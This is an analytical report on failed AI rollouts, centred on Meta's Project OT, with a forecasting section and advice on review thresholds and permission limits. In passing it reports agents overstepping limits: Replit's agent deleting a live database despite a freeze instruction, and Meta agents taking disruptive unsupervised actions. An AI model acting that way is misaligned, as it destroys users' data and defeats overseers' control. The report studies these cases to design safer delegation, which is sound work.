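Development problems include data that nobody could obtain, undefined measures of success and trouble connecting a system to existing software, all of which caused IT projects to fail before AI. The 11 development problems therefore can't be counted as 11 unreliable models. In the public incidents, development problems were more closely linked to the model, and 23 of the 26 concerned its performance.

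None of the six categories covers the effort of checking AI work. A respondent whose project failed for that reason might have ticked "too expensive to maintain" or "difficult to integrate". The study therefore can't show how often checking was responsible, and its absence from the results isn't evidence that it is rarely the cause. Sinch's survey, which covered only governance failures, has a similar gap.

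Respondents to the study also described what would make an organisation return to an abandoned system, a question close to the counterfactual test. They mentioned more time, more staff capacity and a closer partnership with the front-line organisations that would use the system. The paper quotes only a few answers, and none of them is simply a better model.

A study of only withdrawn systems would miss the five that went ahead anyway. In one of these cases, a respondent had told a client that a system for extracting details from leases might invent some of them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". This may be the survey's clearest example of bad incentives.

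### Meta's Project OT

Meta's plan to reorganise itself around AI agents is a much harder case, because its use of agents, its checks on them and its employees' incentives all changed within a few months. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in August, revealed most of the details. It draws on scores of internal documents and recordings, and on conversations with more than 20 people familiar with the company's inner workings.

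Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior team devised Project OT ("Organization Transformation") at a retreat in January 2026. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee the agents. Executives explored scenarios that cut many teams by up to 60%. The company would restructure in two waves, in May and November, and one human-resources executive expected layoffs at least as large as the roughly 25% that Meta had cut three years earlier.

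On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second wave, but the first went ahead the next morning. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles in the same week. By those figures, nearly one in five employees left or changed jobs.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move people into priority areas, such as producing training data for its AI models. It said the 60% figure applied only to scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut the whole company by that much. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta also said the scenarios always included the option of moving people to other work instead of laying them off.

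Meta abandoned a plan to cut many more jobs, but it kept its agents, and at least 11 of its units had adopted small teams called pods by June. Project OT was therefore not a rollback. Reuters couldn't establish why Meta dropped the plan. Staff were in revolt, some investors were questioning the spending on AI, and internal data suggested that agents weren't delivering the expected gains. Any of these could have changed Zuckerberg's mind.

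### More code, but not many more features

The best-known evidence against the agents comes from a June post by Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. He wrote that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen only 36%. According to other internal posts, major technical and security incidents had risen 40%, and staff were spending 70% more time resolving them. Meta declined to comment on these figures.

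Most companies would be pleased with a 36% rise in features, but it was less than Project OT needed. A team that loses 60% of its people has to produce 2.5 times as much per person to maintain its output. If AI caused the whole 36% rise, and features are a fair measure of output, a team could lose about 26% of its people without producing less than it did a year earlier.

The gap between 220% and 36% has several possible explanations. Some of the extra code may have been faulty, or may have waited for slower steps such as testing and product decisions. Some may have served no purpose except to raise engineers' token use, which Gergely reports managers were to look at in performance reviews. Agents may also split the same work into more, smaller changes, which would raise the count without any waste. Infrastructure work doesn't always produce a feature, so the two numbers don't measure the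 start and end of a single process.

Incidents rose 40% while the number of code changes more than tripled, so if all the figures cover the same period, incidents per change fell by more than half. Incidents per new feature hardly changed. The 40% rise therefore doesn't show that a typical AI-written change was riskier than a human one. The agents could still have been unsafe, since many of the extra changes may have been trivial. Each incident also took about 21% longer to resolve, which could be because agents cause more tangled problems or because the engineers who understood the systems had left.

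### The support tool

At the end of May, hackers used Meta's AI support tool to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one that belonged to the Obama White House. The tool helped people who claimed to have lost access to an account, but it didn't properly confirm that the account was theirs.

Gergely blames code that AI had both written and reviewed, together with cuts to the people who would normally have caught the problem. He reports that Instagram's trust and safety team had lost about half its staff to layoffs and reassignment. His account relies on conversations with Meta employees, and he says only that the responsible change looked like one no person had reviewed.

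More than one change would probably have prevented the takeovers. A model better at recognising suspicious requests might have refused some of them, though attackers can keep trying until one works. A rule outside the model allowing recovery codes to be sent only to an address the owner had already confirmed would have been much more dependable. A human reviewer might have noticed that this rule was missing. A fully staffed security team might not have prevented the first takeover but would probably have stopped the rest sooner.

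### Layoffs, reassignments and morale

Gergely reported in June that core teams had to give up 30–50% of their engineers, many of them to work on AI training data. He later put the share at 20–30% for infrastructure and product teams. Some teams lost the people who knew their systems best. Favourable sentiment among employees fell from 74% to 55% in Meta's internal survey, and many employees were angry about software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train agents.

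A company that did all this without any AI would probably also have more incidents and take longer to resolve them. Project OT's new pods had three to five people, but Gergely estimates that a team needs at least six engineers to share emergency duty properly. Better agents might reduce the number of emergencies, but a pod would still have too few people to respond to them.

The order of events helps to separate the effects of the agents from those of the upheaval. TechSpot reports that infrastructure teams warned of reliability problems as early as March. In April, an internal post warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Both warnings came before the layoffs, and the first came before most of the reassignments, so the upheaval can't be the only cause. But Reuters had reported in March that Meta was considering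 large cuts, so staff may already have been worried about their jobs.

Zuckerberg has given two explanations that point to different causes. In a June memo, he told staff that some of the workforce changes had probably been mistakes, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Made 'Mistakes' in AI Workforce Shift* (2026). At a meeting in early July, he said that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months. Aaj News' *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* reports that he also said the company's bets on its new structure hadn't "come to fruition yet".

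The July remark is weaker evidence than it seems. Zuckerberg knows more about Meta's agents than outsiders do, and he had little to gain from admitting that a huge investment was behind schedule. But blaming slow technology is also more comfortable for him than blaming a bad plan. He predicted benefits within three to six months, a period that ends in early January.

### Applying the test to Meta

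Suppose Project OT would have counted as a success if much smaller teams had shipped at least as many features as before, with no increase in incidents.

**More reliable agents** would almost certainly have helped. Staff would have spent less time on incidents, and managers could have trusted more of the code. It's less clear that the plan would have succeeded, because engineers could still have asked reliable agents for pointless code to raise their token counts, and Meta would still have lost people who knew its systems. I would change my answer if Meta could show that most of the unused code was faulty rather than unnecessary.

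**Faster checking** might have let more good code through and kept more bad code out. But if Gergely is right that many changes went live after only an AI review, staff were skipping the human check rather than waiting for it. They might have checked more if checking had been faster, although overworked engineers who feared for their jobs could still have skipped it.

**Different incentives** would probably have reduced the waste. Engineers who didn't expect anyone to count their tokens would have had less reason to generate unneeded code. Without the threat of layoffs, they would also have had more reason to help the agents learn their work. But no public evidence suggests that willing staff could have done the work in teams 60% smaller with the agents of early 2026.

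The restructuring was also partly meant to pay for AI infrastructure, on which Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion this year, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Some of the job cuts might therefore have happened regardless of what the agents could do.

Each cause probably made things worse, but it isn't clear that any single change would have made the plan work. The extreme scenarios required a much larger gain per person than Meta's own figures support, so the plan itself is a strong candidate for the main cause.

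Meta could learn more from data it presumably already has. Some teams used agents heavily and kept their engineers, while others lost a third of their people. If incidents rose just as much in the teams that kept everyone, the layoffs and reassignments weren't the main cause. If incidents rose only in teams that lost people, and did so regardless of how much those teams used agents, then the agents weren't the main cause. The company could also compare how often it later had to undo AI-written and human-written changes of similar size.

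### Verdicts on the other cases

The table applies the same test to failures from earlier sections. High confidence means the public evidence clearly favours the verdict. Medium means at least one other explanation is plausible, and low means several explanations fit about equally well.

| Case | More reliable model? | Cheaper checking? | Different incentives? | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
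| Meta's Project OT | Partly | Partly | Partly | An overambitious plan, made worse by all three | Low |
| Replit | Yes | Probably not | Unknown | A disobedient agent with permission to change live data | High |
| McDonald's | Yes | Partly | Unknown | An unreliable system | Medium |
| Taco Bell's water order | Yes | Yes, if automatic | Unknown | No limit on quantities | Medium |
| Air Canada | Perhaps | No, it was already cheap | Unknown | Nobody compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy | Medium |
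| Klarna | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Too much focus on cost | Medium |
| Commonwealth Bank | No known error | No | Unknown | Misjudged staffing | Medium |
| Deloitte Australia | Probably | No, it was already cheap | Perhaps | Staff didn't check the citations properly | High |
| Office assistants | Probably not | Sometimes | Perhaps | Companies didn't reorganise work around the time saved | Medium |

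None of these companies clearly failed because checking took too much work. At Air Canada and Deloitte, a proper check would have taken little work, but nobody did one. This probably reflects which failures become public more than how common each cause is. A company that finds an AI tool's output takes too long to check can stop using the tool without harming a customer, going before a tribunal, or giving journalists a reason to write about it.

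The "unknown" entries for incentives have a similar explanation. Outsiders can see a wrong refund policy or a deleted database, but they rarely see a manager's bonus terms or the warnings that came before a launch.

The verdict on Meta has the lowest confidence in the table, even though Meta's failure is by far the best documented. If reporters had seen only the support tool's failure, it would look like a simple case of missing safeguards. Internal documents from McDonald's or Klarna might complicate those verdicts just as much, so some of the confidence in the simpler cases may come from how little the public knows about them.

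## What failed rollouts imply for forecasts of automation

The cause of a failed rollout matters for forecasts because some obstacles will disappear much sooner than others. If the manufacturer's agent pays the wrong suppliers, the company may only have to wait for a better model. But a better model won't resolve a disagreement between the company's finance and purchasing departments about who approves an invoice.

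Many people cite failed rollouts as evidence that AI will take over work much more slowly than its test scores suggest. In full, the argument is:

1. Companies tried to delegate work that models score well on.
2. Those attempts failed mainly because the models were unreliable.
3. Reliability improves slowly.
4. Automation will therefore trail benchmark scores by years.

The argument's conclusion could be true even if one of its steps is false, because slow-moving companies could delay automation however good the models are. But how long the delay lasts and which companies it affects depend on its cause.

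### What companies tried, and with which models

Many stalled rollouts didn't involve delegating work to AI. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, which doesn't test whether an agent could do anybody's job.

Companies that did delegate work to AI often used much older models than the date of the news suggests. When Sinch asked about rollbacks in January 2026, a respondent could have been describing an agent from 2024, and the results came out in May. Some delay is hard to avoid because a company has to choose a model, run a pilot, launch the system and discover the problem before a researcher can ask about it.

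Agents' failure rates can change a lot within a few months. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November on the work its researchers hand to agents. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, but a failure rate from March would still have been badly out of date by October.

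A forecaster who blames every failure on outdated models can't learn from failures. Asking the same firms the same question again is a better test. In the Bank of England's panel survey, the productivity gain that firms attribute to AI rose only slightly between two waves, while models improved greatly. That slow rise is stronger evidence for a long delay in automation than any headline failure rate, though it doesn't show what is holding the firms back.

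### How much a stalled rollout reveals about its cause

The public cases are mixed evidence that unreliability was the main problem. It was at McDonald's, but Commonwealth Bank misjudged its staffing, and companies that bought office assistants mostly failed to reorganise work around the time saved. More examples of stalled rollouts may not settle whether unreliability is the main problem, as a simple calculation shows.

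Suppose a forecaster thinks unreliable models and slow organisations are equally likely to be the main limit on automation in some industry. A rollout stalls with probability 0.8 if the main limit is reliability, and 0.6 if it is organisation. When one company reports a stall, the forecaster applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and multiplies the odds that reliability is the main limit by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33. This raises the probability that reliability is the main limit from 50% to only 57%.

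Ten stalled rollouts would be strong evidence if they had stalled independently. But if ten companies bought the same agent in the same spring, their rollouts may all have stalled because the agent couldn't read scanned invoices. In that case, the other nine add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

| What the forecaster learns | The odds multiply by | Probability that reliability is the limit |
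|---|---|---|
| One stall | 1.33 | 57% |
| Ten stalls with one shared cause | 1.33 | 57% |
| Ten stalls with three separate causes | 2.4 | 70% |
| Ten independent stalls | 17.8 | 95% |
| Six independent stalls and four successes | 0.35 | 26% |

With these numbers, a success is half as likely if reliability is the limit (0.2 against 0.4), so each success halves the odds that it is. Six stalls and four successes therefore point towards organisation as the limit, even though most of the rollouts stalled. A forecaster who collects only failures would reach the opposite conclusion. If journalists report stalls and ignore successes, a newspaper story about a stall is about equally likely under both explanations and should hardly change the odds.

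The probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks organisations rarely cause a stall would put them further apart. Even so, a well-designed test can provide as much evidence as several more failures. Suppose a company with a stalled rollout switches to a more reliable model and changes nothing else. If the switch has a 0.6 chance of rescuing the rollout when reliability is the limit and a 0.15 chance when organisation is, a rescue multiplies the odds that reliability was the limit by four, which is almost the same effect as five independent stalls.

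Evidence that models are unreliable can lead a forecaster to expect automation sooner. If a forecaster thinks a two-year delay from unreliable models and a ten-year delay from slow organisations are equally likely, one stall that points to unreliable models reduces the expected delay from 6 years to about 5.4. This applies only to someone who already expected one of these two delays. Someone who expected no delay should move the forecast to a later date.

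### How quickly reliability improves

Rabanser and colleagues provide the best evidence that reliability improves slowly. They found small gains across two years of model releases. METR is more optimistic. It expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to its 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates, but this is an extrapolation.

Even if METR is right, models will become dependable at a task well after they first score well on average. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks *R* times as long as those it completes at the success rate a company needs. If both task lengths double every *T* months, the company has to wait *T* × log₂ *R* months after a model first completes the company's task half the time. On METR's spring figures, *R* is about 8 for 80% success and, by rough extrapolation, about 80 for 95% success.

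| Success rate needed | Wait if task lengths double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 months | 21 months |
| 95% | 25 months | 44 months |

METR first estimated the long-run doubling time at seven months, and growth since 2024 has been faster. Even if reliability improves as fast as average performance, 95% success could still come two to four years later. If reliability improves more slowly, the gap will widen.

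How long companies should wait before delegating work to AI depends on the work. Coding assistants spread immediately because programmers review their suggestions. At the other extreme, Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A test of a few hundred tasks can't show that an agent comes close to that standard, so people could keep doing this kind of work long after models are good enough to do it, because nobody can prove that the models meet the standard.

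### Three views of slow organisations

**Slow diffusion.** In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI's large economic effects will take decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology much more slowly than engineers improve it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and warn that anyone who moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it. Their thesis is about the time between a capability and its effects, so a weak model is no evidence for it.

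For the same reason, a rollout that failed because the model couldn't do the job does little to support them. They would get much better support from a case where the model did the job well and the company still took five years to use it widely. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped write the reliability study, so a forecaster who cites both shouldn't count them as two independent groups of experts.

Electricity is the usual historical comparison. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. They could design new factories this way from the start but had to rebuild old ones.

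If AI follows the same pattern, the delay will be long for old firms and short for new ones. But new firms grow slowly. If firms built around agents gained two percentage points of a market each year, they would have only a fifth of it after ten years. An old company can sometimes buy the benefit without reorganising, however. The manufacturer could send its invoices to a new bookkeeping firm that has used agents from the start. It couldn't outsource its price quotations this way, because they depend on an engineer who knows the factory.

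In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that measured productivity can fall when companies adopt a major new technology. Staff spend time on training, new procedures and better data, and company accounts don't record that time as investment. Measured productivity rises later, when that work increases output.

Suppose six of the manufacturer's 200 employees spend a year redesigning how the company handles orders and invoices. Output falls by about 3% that year while payroll stays the same, so a survey at the end of the year would record a failure. If the new process then lets 200 people do the work of 210, productivity ends up 5% above where it started.

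Baslandze and colleagues think something similar explains why executives report larger gains from AI than their revenue implies. But they also found that typical firms mostly rent AI through subscriptions and have bought little equipment to go with it, unlike in earlier waves of information technology. A company that pays for subscriptions and changes nothing else has no reason to expect a later rise. Some firms may be investing a lot of staff time that doesn't appear in their AI budgets, and only those firms can reasonably describe disappointing results as a temporary dip.

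Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that companies would need to reorganise far less for later agents than for chatbots. Fitting a chatbot into a company's processes takes a lot of tedious work, but he expected companies to bring in capable agents much as they bring in remote employees. If he is right, automation could jump suddenly after years of disappointing rollouts.

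All three views predict plenty of stalled rollouts today, so the stalls don't show which is right. The views differ on what happens once agents can reliably do a particular job. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect old firms to take many more years to automate it, while Aschenbrenner's argument implies that old firms could do so nearly as fast as new ones. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right, the firms that reorganise most should do worse at first and better later.

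Agents may not fit in so easily. A company still has to give an agent a clear task and suitable permissions, and make someone answerable for its mistakes. Meta had capable agents and a chief executive determined to use them, yet it dropped its plans for a second wave of cuts. But Meta's agents were those of early 2026, and Aschenbrenner's argument is about better ones.

### AI use inside Anthropic and OpenAI

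The most impressive evidence of delegation comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic and OpenAI report on their own products, and each gains if customers and investors believe agents can do most of the work. They also have nearly ideal conditions, because their staff are technical, much of their work is code that software can test, and the people who can fix an agent work at the same company.

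Anthropic says in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a figure repeated in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The figure covers only code, which is part of the company's work. The Rundown AI reports another Anthropic measure, which found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time a person would need and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

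The two figures are compatible. If writing code is 25–35% of software development, as Dubach estimated, writing nine-tenths of the code is 23–32% of the work. The match with 26% is partly luck, because the measures differ. In February Claude had led less than 1% of the work, so even if the ratings are generous, the change was extremely fast for any workplace.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of the checks researchers gave them on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. The agents worked in the same company for the same managers, so slow organisation probably doesn't explain the difference. This is fairly good evidence that the models' limits still matter, even where everyone wants to delegate.

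Tasks counted as successes may also have needed a lot of human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and increasingly limit progress.

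Measures of activity are easy to mistake for measures of output. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and by October the figure had risen to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as more than three days of "research output", but the measure also counts any day an agent spends on a useless experiment. Researchers do seem to value the help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, though, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop".

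Very few other companies have tried anything on this scale. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, seven to nine times what the median American firm in the survey of financial executives expected to spend per employee in all of 2026. Even among Anthropic's business customers, users outside coding average less than $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Ordinary offices may have large gains to come, or their work may offer fewer uses for agents. We can't tell which from their failed rollouts, because so few of them have used agents this heavily.

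In an outside assessment, METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

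Outsiders can't fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even if the result is right, much of the extra code doesn't speed up progress, since AI writes nearly all the code while progress has roughly doubled. But a doubling within a year or so is hard to reconcile with the view that every organisation needs decades to benefit from AI. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

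### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

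| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
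| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment (most forecasters) | Nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual result of 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, including several of his own, so his table isn't a neutral sample.

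Todd's last row supports the view that automation trails benchmark scores. People who badly underestimated the models were still right that the economy would look much the same. Anyone who raised their economic forecasts to match the surprising test results would have been wrong so far. But 18 months without a large effect fits a delay of three years about as well as one of twenty.

The revenue figures suggest that companies are adopting AI faster than forecasters expected. But revenue includes what customers pay for tokens that staff use only to meet a target. $100 billion is also about a thousandth of the world's annual output, so even if AI were worth several times its price to the companies that buy it, its effect would be hard to see in GDP.

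A forecast of when AI will outperform people in every office job would be a poor guide to when any particular job will change. The forecast date depends on the job that is hardest for AI, and AI could surpass invoice clerks decades earlier. Such a forecast is also about what AI can do, and companies could still take years to adopt it.

Long-range forecasts can also be much too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the median was nearly three decades too late, which should make forecasters less confident in any median several decades away. But it would be a mistake to bring every date forward by the same amount, because automating a company's work can require reorganising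 the company, and checking a proof does not.

Forecasters could learn more from a narrower question, such as when half of mid-sized manufacturers will pay most supplier invoices without an employee opening them. Surveys could measure this the same way every year. Forecasters should separately estimate when agents will be accurate enough on new invoices to do this work. If agents meet that standard in 2027 and most manufacturers still open every invoice in 2032, slow organisations would explain the delay much better than unreliable models would.

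## How to design delegation that holds up

A company deciding whether to hand its invoices to an agent this year needs an arrangement that still works when the agent fails, not a forecast of automation. Most companies with agents in live use have settled on short tasks, narrow permissions and frequent human checks.

### What companies with working agents do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users, and they surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses that described a system in live use or in a pilot.

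Reliability was the biggest obstacle. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of practitioners chose "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The performance category also includes robustness and the ability to handle more work, so the share for reliability alone is lower, but the interviews also indicated that reliability was the main obstacle.

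The teams mostly dealt with unreliability by restricting their agents. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Short tasks leave less room for errors to build up. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of the work in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, with some freedom within each step.

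About three-quarters of respondents relied on people to check their agents' output, although only 31 answered that question. Two of the teams interviewed reduced the amount of human checking by having a second model score each answer. Experts then reviewed only the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest.

The study can't show that these restrictions cause success, because it left out agents that never reached a pilot. Teams with looser agents may have failed more often, or there may have been no such teams. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they present their results as evidence of how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams also used 2025 models, so a team starting now could probably allow its agents more steps.

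A larger 2026 survey by the consultancy Bain found similar caution. Of 951 companies, only 7% ran fully autonomous agents in live use, 38% required human approval, and 32% let agents work within set limits and pass exceptions to a person. Bain criticizes many companies for approving budgets that assumed full automation, though it has no objection to the human checks themselves. If the manufacturer's business case assumed that an agent would handle all thousand monthly invoices without a clerk, and 300 still go to one, it will get at most 70% of the planned savings, before subtracting the cost of the agent.

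Half of the companies that met their savings targets let agents work within set limits or more independently, compared with 38% of those that fell short. Greater autonomy may have produced the savings, or companies with better data and easier work may have been able to allow more autonomy. If the second explanation is right, a company that removed its approvals because of this comparison might not see the same savings.

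*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that companies became much more cautious last summer. The trade publication VentureBeat asked whether companies would let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year. In August, 56% said so, and a little over half of that group already allowed it.

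Few companies rewrite such plans in a month, so much of the fall may be due to who answered. The two surveys drew on separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and August's had only 140 respondents. More of August's respondents than July's had the final say on buying AI. The share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job roles can't explain the whole fall, but the two surveys still reached different decision-makers.

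In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations tested agents and other AI features before launch said that at least one had passed and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Like Sinch's rollback figure, this counts organisations rather than agents, so it doesn't show how often tests miss problems, but it does show that agents and features that pass still need checking after launch.

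Some early adopters also reduced the number of jobs they gave to agents. Kyndryl, a technology services company, counted its agents for the first year, then stopped because it learned little from the count, according to Lazzaro. Salesforce cut its agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started with sales invoices for a single product line, whose prices vary with the by-products in each load. After six months and about $500 million in invoices, it reported significant savings and planned to extend the system to other products. These are the companies' own accounts, and Salesforce sells agents. But Freeport-McMoRan's approach would have suited the manufacturer, because a failure in one product line would have left the others unaffected.

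### Deciding which cases a person should see

Human approval of every case is safe but expensive, and the companies in these surveys mostly chose their level of review by judgment. READY, the framework from Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI, offers a way to calculate it. The agent completes each case and states how confident it is. The company accepts the confident results and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

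*R* = *c* *a* + (1 − *c*) *a*ₕ

- *c* is the share of cases the company accepts without review.
- *a* is the agent's accuracy on those accepted cases.
- *a*ₕ is the share of reviewed cases that come out right.

The company first sets a target for *R*. It runs the agent on past cases with known answers and tries different confidence thresholds. It picks the cheapest rule that meets the target, usually the one with the least review. Then it freezes the rule and tests it on fresh cases. The rule qualifies only if the lower end of the statistical range for *R*, not just the average, meets the target. If the rule fails, the company can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases.

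Freezing the rule matters because when many thresholds are tried on one set of cases, the best result is partly luck. Chatrath and colleagues guarded against this by choosing rules that beat the target by five percentage points on the first set. With that margin, 95% of the rules they tried across a range of targets met their target on fresh cases, compared with 46% without it.

They tested the method on a clinical audit. Sixteen agent systems read patient records and answered questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system worked through 750 cases, half for choosing the rule and half for testing it. On the first half, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed a person to review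 only 29.6%.

The difference comes from how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. By the formula, about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% of those from GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, this separation had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer can't infer it from a benchmark score.

GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, which left so few possible thresholds that it qualified only when a person reviewed every case.

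A target of 76% is low, and the audit's results are much worse at higher targets. At 85%, every system needed review on more than 90% of cases. This is partly because Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the agent is right less often on the cases it keeps, no rule can reach a target of 90%.

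### An example with invoices

Suppose the manufacturer wants 95% of its invoices handled correctly, and its clerk gets 98% of reviewed invoices right. It can choose between two agents that are each right on 80% of all invoices. One agent's confidence helps predict its errors, and it is 94% accurate on the 70% of invoices where it is most confident. The other agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, so it is 80% accurate on any group of invoices the company accepts.

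| Out of 1,000 invoices | Informative confidence | Uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 700 | 167 |
| Errors among those | 42 | 33 |
| Reviewed by the clerk | 300 | 833 |
| Errors left after review | 6 | 17 |
| Share handled correctly | 95.2% | 95.0% |

The first agent needs review on 30% of invoices and the second on about 83%, so the manufacturer would have automated very little with the second.

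If the clerk gets 97% of reviewed invoices right instead of 98%, the first arrangement falls to 94.9% and misses the target. The clerk's accuracy could easily drop that much, because the agent passes on the hardest invoices and people tend to over-trust automated systems. The manufacturer should therefore measure the clerk's accuracy on the invoices the agent escalates.

A rule that only just meets its target is also very hard to confirm. If the first arrangement's true accuracy is 95.2%, the manufacturer would need roughly 27,000 fresh invoices, or more than two years' worth, to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 95%. The manufacturer should review more invoices instead. If reviewing 40% of them raised accuracy on the accepted ones to 96%, overall accuracy would reach 96.8%, and several hundred fresh invoices would probably be enough to confirm that the arrangement meets its target.

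A new model, tool or kind of invoice requires running the agent again on fresh cases, because the earlier result may no longer hold. A change in the target or the clerk's pay only requires recalculating from saved results. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent that had worked well.

READY also counts every failure equally unless the company adds an optional, separate limit on severe ones. Without that limit, the 48 invoices that still go wrong in the first arrangement would count the same whether all were misfiled costs or one was a large payment to a stranger. A company therefore needs both review rules and measures that limit the harm a single failure can do.

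### Limits on authority

Read-only access to the live data would have stopped Replit's agent from deleting Jason Lemkin's database, however it interpreted his instruction to freeze all changes.

Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work this way. One agent investigates software faults and can write a bug report for an engineer but can't alter the live system. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. Some agents can make changes only in a sandbox (an isolated environment), where automatic checks examine the changes before they go live.

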